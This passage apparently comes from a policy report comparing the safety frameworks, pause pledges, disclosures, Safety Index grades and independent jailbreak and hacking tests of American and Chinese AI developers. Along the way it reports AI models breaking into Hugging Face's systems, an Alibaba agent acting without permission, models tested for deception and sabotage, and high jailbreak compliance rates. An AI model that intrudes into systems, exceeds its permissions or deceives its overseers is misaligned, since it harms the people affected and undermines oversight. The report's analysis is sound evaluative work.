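OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to models that misbehave during internal use, which the earlier version had barely covered. But the article concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. That criticism also applies to Anthropic's "strong argument", since Anthropic judges how strong the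 argument is.

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. The *Preparedness Framework* has a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical tier for cyber risk can require a halt to development. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same definition, but OpenAI may continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

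The other three American developers have frameworks too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. An internal body must find the safety argument adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, sets limits on test scores measured with safeguards in place. The model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. These numerical limits make a breach easy to recognise,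 but the limit on lying is lenient.

All five companies keep the final decision for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have more detailed arrangements for outside review than for letting an outsider stop a release, so a company's good faith matters a great deal even when its framework is public.

### How the pledges to pause weakened

Anthropic's first policy came close to an unconditional promise. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version, which Williams and Freund call the most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), removed that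 commitment.

Anthropic's explanation is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research:

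- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

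These two situations leave out the one that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it added a reminder that it remains free to do so. It would be hard to hold Anthropic to this, since it could consider pausing and then carry on. It would also be hard to hold the company to Amodei's statement that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, because only Anthropic knows what it believes.

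Under the competitor clauses, a careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from the second promise, so keeping Chinese companies below that level could make the promise more likely to bind. But a careless American developer with such a model would also release Anthropic. And delaying only the Chinese companies wouldn't put Anthropic in the first situation if OpenAI or Google was close behind.

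Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change. It also says that the situation it feared, having to pause while others kept going, hadn't yet arisen. But a company that had meant "we will pause if our rivals do" could have written that in 2023. Withdrawing a promise before it falls due isn't quite the same as breaking it, but it leaves anyone who relied on the promise in much the same position.

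Anthropic's record on smaller promises is easier to judge. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, but weak testing is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

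In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic revised the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly changed the risk. That may well be right, but the timing illustrates a general problem. A company learns most about a threshold just before crossing it, which is also when its promise is hardest to keep.

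Some of Anthropic's newer promises are easier to check. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing its system with bounties it ran between April and September. However, Anthropic assessed the result itself, and it describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments.

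OpenAI tied its safeguards to its competitors' behaviour earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and could now release even one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. The actual text is stricter than that, and lets OpenAI lower its requirements only if it confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, finds that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, the least careful developer could end up setting the standard, with OpenAI only slightly above it. Meta's word "uniquely" could have a similar effect, since a model doesn't uniquely enable anything that a rival's model already enables.

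Under these frameworks, how risky one developer is depends partly on how risky others are. A careless release in China could weaken American safeguards, and a careless American release could equally weaken Chinese ones if Chinese companies reason in the same way. Google DeepMind has likewise written that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's test case

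OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold got its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August the company said it was slowing work on Astra, a forthcoming model that might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously slowed a model over cyber concerns. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and said it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested its protections.

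OpenAI may have kept its promise, even though delaying parts of the work sounds like less than a halt. The promise applied only until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and it may have done so before the work continued. An outsider would need to know the date of that internal decision to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. This makes the commitment very hard to check, although it looked like one of the firmest in any American framework.

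OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework while Astra was in development, so it probably didn't finish in time. This wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to make the update by then.

It is also somewhat unclear who was assessing the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework gives formal responsibility to the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could have reorganised the team without breaking a promise, even if the group then had fewer experts to rely on.

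By November OpenAI described practices that went beyond its 2025 framework. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. It introduced many of these measures after July, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The measures sound like substantial improvements, but describing them as current practice doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping them.

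### The Chinese commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These were the first such commitments to include a Chinese developer. Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). Signatories promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, to plan what they would do if a model came close to posing them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise to publish is a commitment in the full sense because anyone can check whether a framework has appeared. Z.ai seems to have missed the deadline.

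In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. According to Singer, all but Z.ai were making this kind of commitment for the first time. The wording is similar to that of the Seoul commitments, and in places identical. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese text is broader in some areas. It covers data and infrastructure security more fully and includes a specific line on open-source models, which matters for companies that publish their weights.

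The biggest difference is that the Chinese commitments set no red lines. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds that a developer shouldn't cross and the steps it would take on reaching them. Without a threshold, it is hard to show that a company has broken its commitment, since almost any amount of testing would satisfy a promise to test. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to show support for AI.

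The Chinese commitments may have stronger government backing, though. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised them under the guidance of a government ministry, and a think tank under the same ministry announced them. Singer points out that the alliance's voluntary pledges of 2019 and 2020 led to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that ignored such a pledge might face more than bad publicity. But this pressure works mostly out of public view, so it gives foreign observers little evidence of whether companies comply.

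When the alliance restated the commitments in July 2025, DeepSeek was no longer among the signatories. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, but its absence could also have an ordinary explanation, so it is weak evidence of a change in position. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI. The same alliance led that effort. Anthropic withdrew its oldest commitment that same month.

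The closest Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, if a model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, its developer should release it only with stronger safeguards and under tighter control. If the model crosses a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

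On paper this is about as demanding as OpenAI's rule for Critical models. But no commercial developer wrote it, and its publication didn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything, so it isn't evidence of Chinese companies' practices. It may still influence those companies indirectly. AI Safety in China reports that in March 2026 China's main standards body for AI safety set up a dedicated working group and made Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, its chair. At the group's first meeting he called on members to anticipate frontier risks.

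It isn't clear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot has published its own framework since June 2026, so anyone who wants to cite the lack of one as evidence should check first. AI Safety in China reported on 15 October that ByteDance had a new safety department. The department is a sign of investment, but its importance depends on whether it can hold back a model the rest of the company wants to release.

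### Does a missing framework mean a less careful company?

Anyone who infers carelessness from the lack of a framework is assuming that careful companies would have published one. How strong the inference is depends on how much more often careful companies publish than careless ones do, and this may differ between the two countries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the developers in each country are careless. In China, 20 per cent of careful developers publish a framework and 5 per cent of careless ones do. The chance that a Chinese developer without a framework is careless is then

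0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent

which is barely above the 50 per cent we started with. In the United States, suppose that every careful developer publishes a framework and so do 90 per cent of careless ones. The chance that an American developer with a framework is careless is

0.90 / (0.90 + 1.00) = 47 per cent

The two companies' probabilities of being careful differ by only seven percentage points, even though one has published a framework and the other has not. If 90 per cent of careful developers and 30 per cent of careless ones published frameworks in both countries, the probabilities would be 88 and 25 per cent, and the missing framework would be strong evidence of carelessness.

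American and Chinese developers seem to face different pressures to publish safety frameworks. American developers face laws that require them, and Amodei writes that job candidates favour companies with responsible practices, which pushes rivals to copy those practices. Chinese developers have mainly had a collective pledge organised under a ministry. A missing framework is therefore fairly weak evidence about DeepSeek's safety practices, since DeepSeek never signed the Seoul promise to publish one. It would be stronger evidence against Z.ai, which did sign.

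A company's promises can be a poor guide to its practice, as Anthropic's withdrawn pledge shows. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, though no pledge obliged it to. Someone who judged Anthropic only by its framework over those nine months would have concluded that it was becoming less cautious, when at least in this respect it was becoming more so. A published framework also does not guarantee safe practice, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while its framework was in force.

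A Chinese company that follows an unpublished procedure is harder to assess. AI Safety in China reported in September and October that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted its Kimi models' help with offensive hacking. Either company may have followed an internal rule or improvised, and a staged release can also have commercial reasons. If Z.ai does have a rule as strict as OpenAI's rule for High models, keeping it private would not make its current model less safe, and it would be a mistake to call the company less careful for doing so.

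Over time, though, the secrecy could matter. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, critics compared the old and new texts and objected within days. If Z.ai dropped an unpublished rule before its next model, nobody outside would know, and employees who disagreed would have no public promise to cite. Publication is therefore better evidence of how a company might behave under pressure than of how safe its current model is. The decision to release a model matters even more for a company that releases its weights than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because it can't withdraw the model if it later finds that it broke its own rule.

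## Developers' own safety tests, disclosure, and outside ratings

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, publishing the results and acting on them are separate steps. A company might test whether its model helps with biological weapons and tell nobody, or publish a worrying result and release the model anyway. Acting on the results makes a model safer, but a company can hardly act on a danger it never looked for. Publishing mainly helps outsiders. Anthropic's figure of three in 13 leading Chinese developers counts only those that had published any safety test results, so it could miss companies that tested without publishing.

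### What came with each model

American developers usually release a major model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the faults they found. Chinese developers usually release a technical report, which is mostly about how they built the model and how well it performs. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is a broad comparison of American and Chinese developers that grades nine companies. The institute's staff recorded which dangers each company had reported testing for by 3 June, and who did the testing. The table gives their findings for five models. Where the table names testers, the system card includes at least some results.

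| Danger | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5 | Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, with 11 expert testers and Dyno Therapeutics | OpenAI, SecureBio, CAISI | None reported | No details | None reported |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, UK AISI | OpenAI, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | None reported | One benchmark score, given as a measure of skill | None reported |
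| Automating AI research | Anthropic | OpenAI | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Deception and sabotage by the model | Anthropic, UK AISI | OpenAI, Apollo Research | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Manipulating people | Anthropic | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The American system cards are much easier to check on some dangers than on others. Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 good at drawing together published work on biological and chemical weapons but weak at anything new. The model solved 96 per cent of 35 hacking challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic concedes that the newest models have nearly reached the top score on tests of this type. To decide whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees.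 It also ran tests on research tasks but didn't base the decision on them. Readers can't check the officer's conclusion as they could check a score.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's understanding of laboratory work with questions about 52 experimental protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 PhD scientists. To see whether the model could speed up AI research, OpenAI asked it to find 41 real bugs from the company's experiments. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models but found no severe cases. It reported no tests of manipulation, which fits its 2025 decision to remove persuasion from its main safety framework.

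Both companies provided versions of their models that refuse less, so testers could see more of what the models can do. If a model refuses to discuss a virus, testers learn little about how much it would help someone who got past the refusal.

DeepSeek published much less on safety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the V4 models, runs to more than 50 pages but has no safety section, and its evaluation sections report no tests of weapons knowledge, jailbreaks or deception. DeepSeek does know how to run careful evaluations. It had human judges compare V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks without knowing which model had written which answer. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52 per cent said yes. Either DeepSeek didn't test V4 for dangerous capabilities or it chose not to report the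 tests. Unreported tests would be better for safety than no tests, but nobody outside the company could use the results.

The V4 report also describes a practice that could help with safety, but DeepSeek presents it as engineering, so anyone who looked only for a section called "safety" would miss it. DeepSeek runs AI agents in isolated environments during training and logs every command and its result. It says the log lets interrupted jobs resume and lets staff trace or replay what happened. The log could also help staff catch a model trying to break out or cheat, but DeepSeek doesn't mention using it for that.

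DeepSeek has published safety tests before, in the supplementary material to its September 2025 paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an older version of GPT-4o, and as better once it added a separate system for controlling risky conversations. It warned that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that anyone could weaken the model's protections with further training. The account was frank, but by then people had been able to use R1 for eight months. DeepSeek had released it on 20 January under a licence that allowed free reproduction, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Nature* sends papers to outside referees, which may be why DeepSeek included so much on safety there and published nothing comparable for V4.

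Z.ai seems to have run safety tests on GLM-5 without publishing the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, the version Z.ai released was the one that had gone through its final safety evaluations, which implies that evaluations took place, but Z.ai didn't describe what they covered. It also told the institute that it hadn't commissioned any outside testing before release. Its technical report gives a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presents the score as an achievement, whereas Anthropic used the same test to assess the danger from Opus 4.7.

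The institute's staff found no reported danger tests for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, but its reviewers praised the company for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. The reviewers thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission, and they may have had that in mind. If so, a search limited to release documents would understate how much Alibaba discloses.

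These comparisons are already somewhat dated. GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 came out after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and it doesn't grade Moonshot. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists Epoch Capabilities Index scores for many recent models, and Kimi K3 has the highest of the Chinese ones, at 157.4. The original V4-Pro scores 149.1 and its August version 155.3. That 6.2-point gain equals about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The American developers have also replaced the models in the table, so the comparison describes both sides' habits in the first half of 2026.

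### From results to decisions

Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4.7 would significantly help someone make known biological or chemical weapons, so it concluded that the model needed protections at least as strong as those it already used against that danger. It also tried to reduce the model's hacking ability during training. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" for both biology and cyberattacks, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards. Meta found that its Muse Spark model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, added some, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for release. All three companies disclosed a danger and described what they had done about it, but each also judged for itself whether it had done enough.

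xAI tested and published without showing that the results mattered. Its model card for Grok 4.1 reports that the model scored worse than its predecessor on both deception and manipulation, but assigns it no risk level. The institute's reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. Z.ai and Moonshot may have done the opposite with GLM-5.3 and Kimi, since staged release and limits on offensive hacking are actions, whatever tests lay behind them. Someone who ranked these companies by what they publish would put xAI first, even though it has shown less sign of acting on what it found.

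The leading American companies also leave out some of the most informative checks. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps with a dangerous task by comparing people who attempt it with the model and people who attempt it without. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute examined, although Anthropic had run one for Opus 4.6. None had commissioned independent experts to verify its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Outside testers run their own experiments, so they can miss mistakes in the developer's.

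Outside testers' freedom also varies. OpenAI gave its testers two to three weeks with GPT-5.5, and it has the final say over which of their findings go into the system card. It pays some of them, but payment never depends on the results. OpenAI put the model into broad use inside the company before the testing finished, whereas Meta had outside testers finish before it did the same with Muse Spark. The order hardly matters for misuse by the public, because both tests came before public release. It matters a lot for loss of control, since a model that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere can do so as soon as employees start using it. The institute's reviewers still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Meta fourth, largely because OpenAI tested for more dangers.

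Bug bounties differ in a similar way. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many dangerous questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. xAI's programme covers only ordinary security faults, not the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### The AI Safety Index

The Index grades companies on this record and much other evidence, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score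 for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33). The averages for the two countries are

American: (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) / 5 = 1.78

Chinese: (0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.74

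which leaves a gap of 1.04. The spread among the American companies alone is 2.66 − 0.65 = 2.01, nearly twice as large. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its exact score. It is a better guide to the order, because in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one, the American company scores higher. The two exceptions are xAI's scores against Z.ai and Alibaba.

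News coverage has tended to emphasize either the gap between American and Chinese companies or the industry as a whole. The Independent reported the previous edition, from December 2025, partly as a contest in which American companies had the best marks and Chinese ones the lowest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July edition as a story about the whole industry. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem and points out that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Its point about the failing grades is true but understates the gap, since four of the five American companies got above a D− and no Chinese company did.

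The simple average may also be the wrong comparison for selective slowing. If the concern is that a single system will settle the outcome for everyone, it matters which American company would build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, and using only their scores would widen the gap with the Chinese companies to 1.58. If the concern is that every capable system adds risk, xAI counts as well, and by this measure it would be a stronger candidate for slowing than Alibaba or Z.ai. Neither calculation measures the companies' relative risk, because the scores leave out how capable each company's models are and how many people use them.

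Mistral's last place suggests another explanation for the low Chinese scores. Like DeepSeek and Z.ai, Mistral is a smaller company that trails the leaders and publishes model weights. Perhaps such companies spend less on safety documents wherever they are based. This would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions. Alibaba doesn't fit the pattern because it is a very large company. Nine companies are also too few to reliably separate the effects of size, position and country.

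The gap has narrowed slightly. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the same five American companies averaged 1.76, while Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 0.50, a gap of 1.26. A year later, Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 0.68, and the gap for the same seven companies was 1.11. The institute has changed some indicators and reviewers since the 2025 edition, which could easily explain a change this small.

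### How much of the gap is openness

A low score could mean that a company does little about safety or that it doesn't disclose much of what it does. The institute concedes that it often can't tell which, because companies control what they disclose. Comparing scores across domains is one way to estimate how much each explanation contributes. The table below converts the published letter grades back into points. The averages are approximate because any score below 0.7 is published as an F, which the table counts as zero.

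| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap between American and Chinese developers' grades almost disappears in the "current harms" category, which depends least on what companies choose to publish. For that category, reviewers looked at safety benchmarks designed by outside researchers, along with privacy, reported incidents and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. The gap is largest in risk assessment, where a company that tests in private gets the same grade as one that doesn't test.

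This is fairly strong evidence that the Index partly measures openness, but it doesn't show that Chinese practices are as good. DeepSeek got a D− for current harms, so the Chinese average hides a real difference between companies. The American average is low mainly because of xAI and Meta, and without xAI it would be 1.85. Reviewers also marked companies down for lawsuits and scandals, which are more likely for a company with hundreds of millions of users in countries with active courts and newspapers. The benchmarks mostly test fairly ordinary use, so a model can do well on them and still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

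Secret testing could explain only part of the gap in overall scores. If all three Chinese companies had privately run danger tests as good as the American average, and the reviewers had known, their risk assessment scores would have risen by up to 1.78 points. Risk assessment is one of six domains, so their overall scores would have risen by up to 1.78 / 6 = 0.30, and the gap would have shrunk from 1.04 to about 0.74. Secrecy could explain the rest only if the companies had also hidden good frameworks, governance and research. Some may have, but it seems unlikely that all the missing evidence would be favourable.

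The institute's survey let companies provide information they hadn't published. Its 35 questions covered subjects such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. Answering could help a company by supplying evidence, and also because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered. Cumming (2025), announcing the previous edition for the institute, called companies' participation in the survey a "win for transparency".

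But responding appears to have helped Z.ai little. It scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not respond. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, whereas the institute found no public mention of any at Alibaba or DeepSeek. All three got an F for risk assessment. If Chinese companies expect an honest answer to earn the same grade as no answer, they have little reason to respond next time.

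Some of the other indicators favor American companies for reasons that have little to do with safety. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company reports to a process run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and another is whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice. A third is whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That is a political position, which a company could reject while still testing its models thoroughly.

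To allow for Chinese regulation, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain. It warned them that Chinese companies might publish fewer voluntary commitments because their government has different expectations, but it didn't tell them how many points to allow for this. The allowance probably made little difference in the risk assessment domain, because the summary listed no binding national rule in China on the most extreme dangers. A Shenzhen rule requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply to the Chinese companies in the Index, which are based elsewhere. The institute also says that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' leadership on safety.

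Whether a company adopted a safeguard freely or a regulator required it matters for judging the company's character, but much less for comparing risk, because the safeguard protects people equally well either way. American companies' system cards aren't purely voluntary either. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Part of the American lead in disclosure therefore reflects American law, and a Chinese company could disclose as much without becoming any safer.

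The institute lists other limitations. It can't verify what companies tell it, so it assumes official reports are true. It can't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and safety culture is hard to observe from outside. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody else can see how much they disagreed. With at most seven people grading each domain and no fixed weights, a difference like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing, and even the 0.22 gap between Alibaba and xAI is weak evidence of a real difference. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

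The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes it as a non-profit that has raised concerns about intelligent machines and had early support from Elon Musk. The institute says the Index is meant to put pressure on companies' reputations. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor grades in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). An organisation that wants stricter rules benefits when every company looks bad, which is a reason to treat the absolute grades with caution. It has no such obvious reason to grade Chinese companies below American ones, and it gave Musk's company xAI an F despite his early support.

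## Independent tests of American and Chinese models

Safeguard strength is how reliably a model, or the product built around it, avoids doing harm. It covers how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well those refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, and whether the model stays within the limits its operator sets. Capability is how much the model could do without safeguards. Testers have to measure the two separately, because a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a capable model with good safeguards.

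Some of CAISI's results give a sense of the trade-off. In ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7 per cent with its outer safeguards switched off. CAISI also checked ten of the tasks for refusals, and GLM-5.2 never refused. If points measured help to an attacker, GPT-5.5's safeguards would have to remove

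1 − 21.4/40.7 = 47 per cent

of that help before GPT-5.5 became the less useful of the two. Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent, so its safeguards would have to remove 63 per cent.

This calculation is crude, partly because attackers can try again. If a safeguard stops 90 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But a company that runs the model itself can notice the failed attempts and close the account.

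### Requests for harmful help

The jailbreak figures Anthropic quotes, 94 per cent compliance for DeepSeek and 8 per cent for American models, come from a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, attributes the 94 per cent figure to R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek models gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted uses 95 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

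Ten months later GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one could leave the attacker with little of use. Each of the 30 answers moves the rate by just over three percentage points, which is far too little to turn 94 per cent into a low figure. The test shows that the 2025 DeepSeek result is a poor guide to Chinese models in general, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek improved, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different company.

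GLM-5.2 was weaker on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not score the answers for accuracy, so some of the detail may have been wrong. Some evidence suggests, though, that Chinese models are capable enough in biology for this to matter. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the August version of DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make laboratory work easier to troubleshoot.

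Chinese testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested 15 open coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four GLM models and two from DeepSeek. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced adversarial prompts and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

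CAICT tested no American models, so its rates can't show whether American or Chinese developers are more careful. The rates are still useful corroboration, because a body under a Chinese ministry has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), most of the results are anonymous, which spares the companies some embarrassment. One of the anonymous results is for a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled under adversarial prompts. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models and offered certificates, so a company with a weak model can choose not to take part.

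### Hacking without an obvious bad purpose

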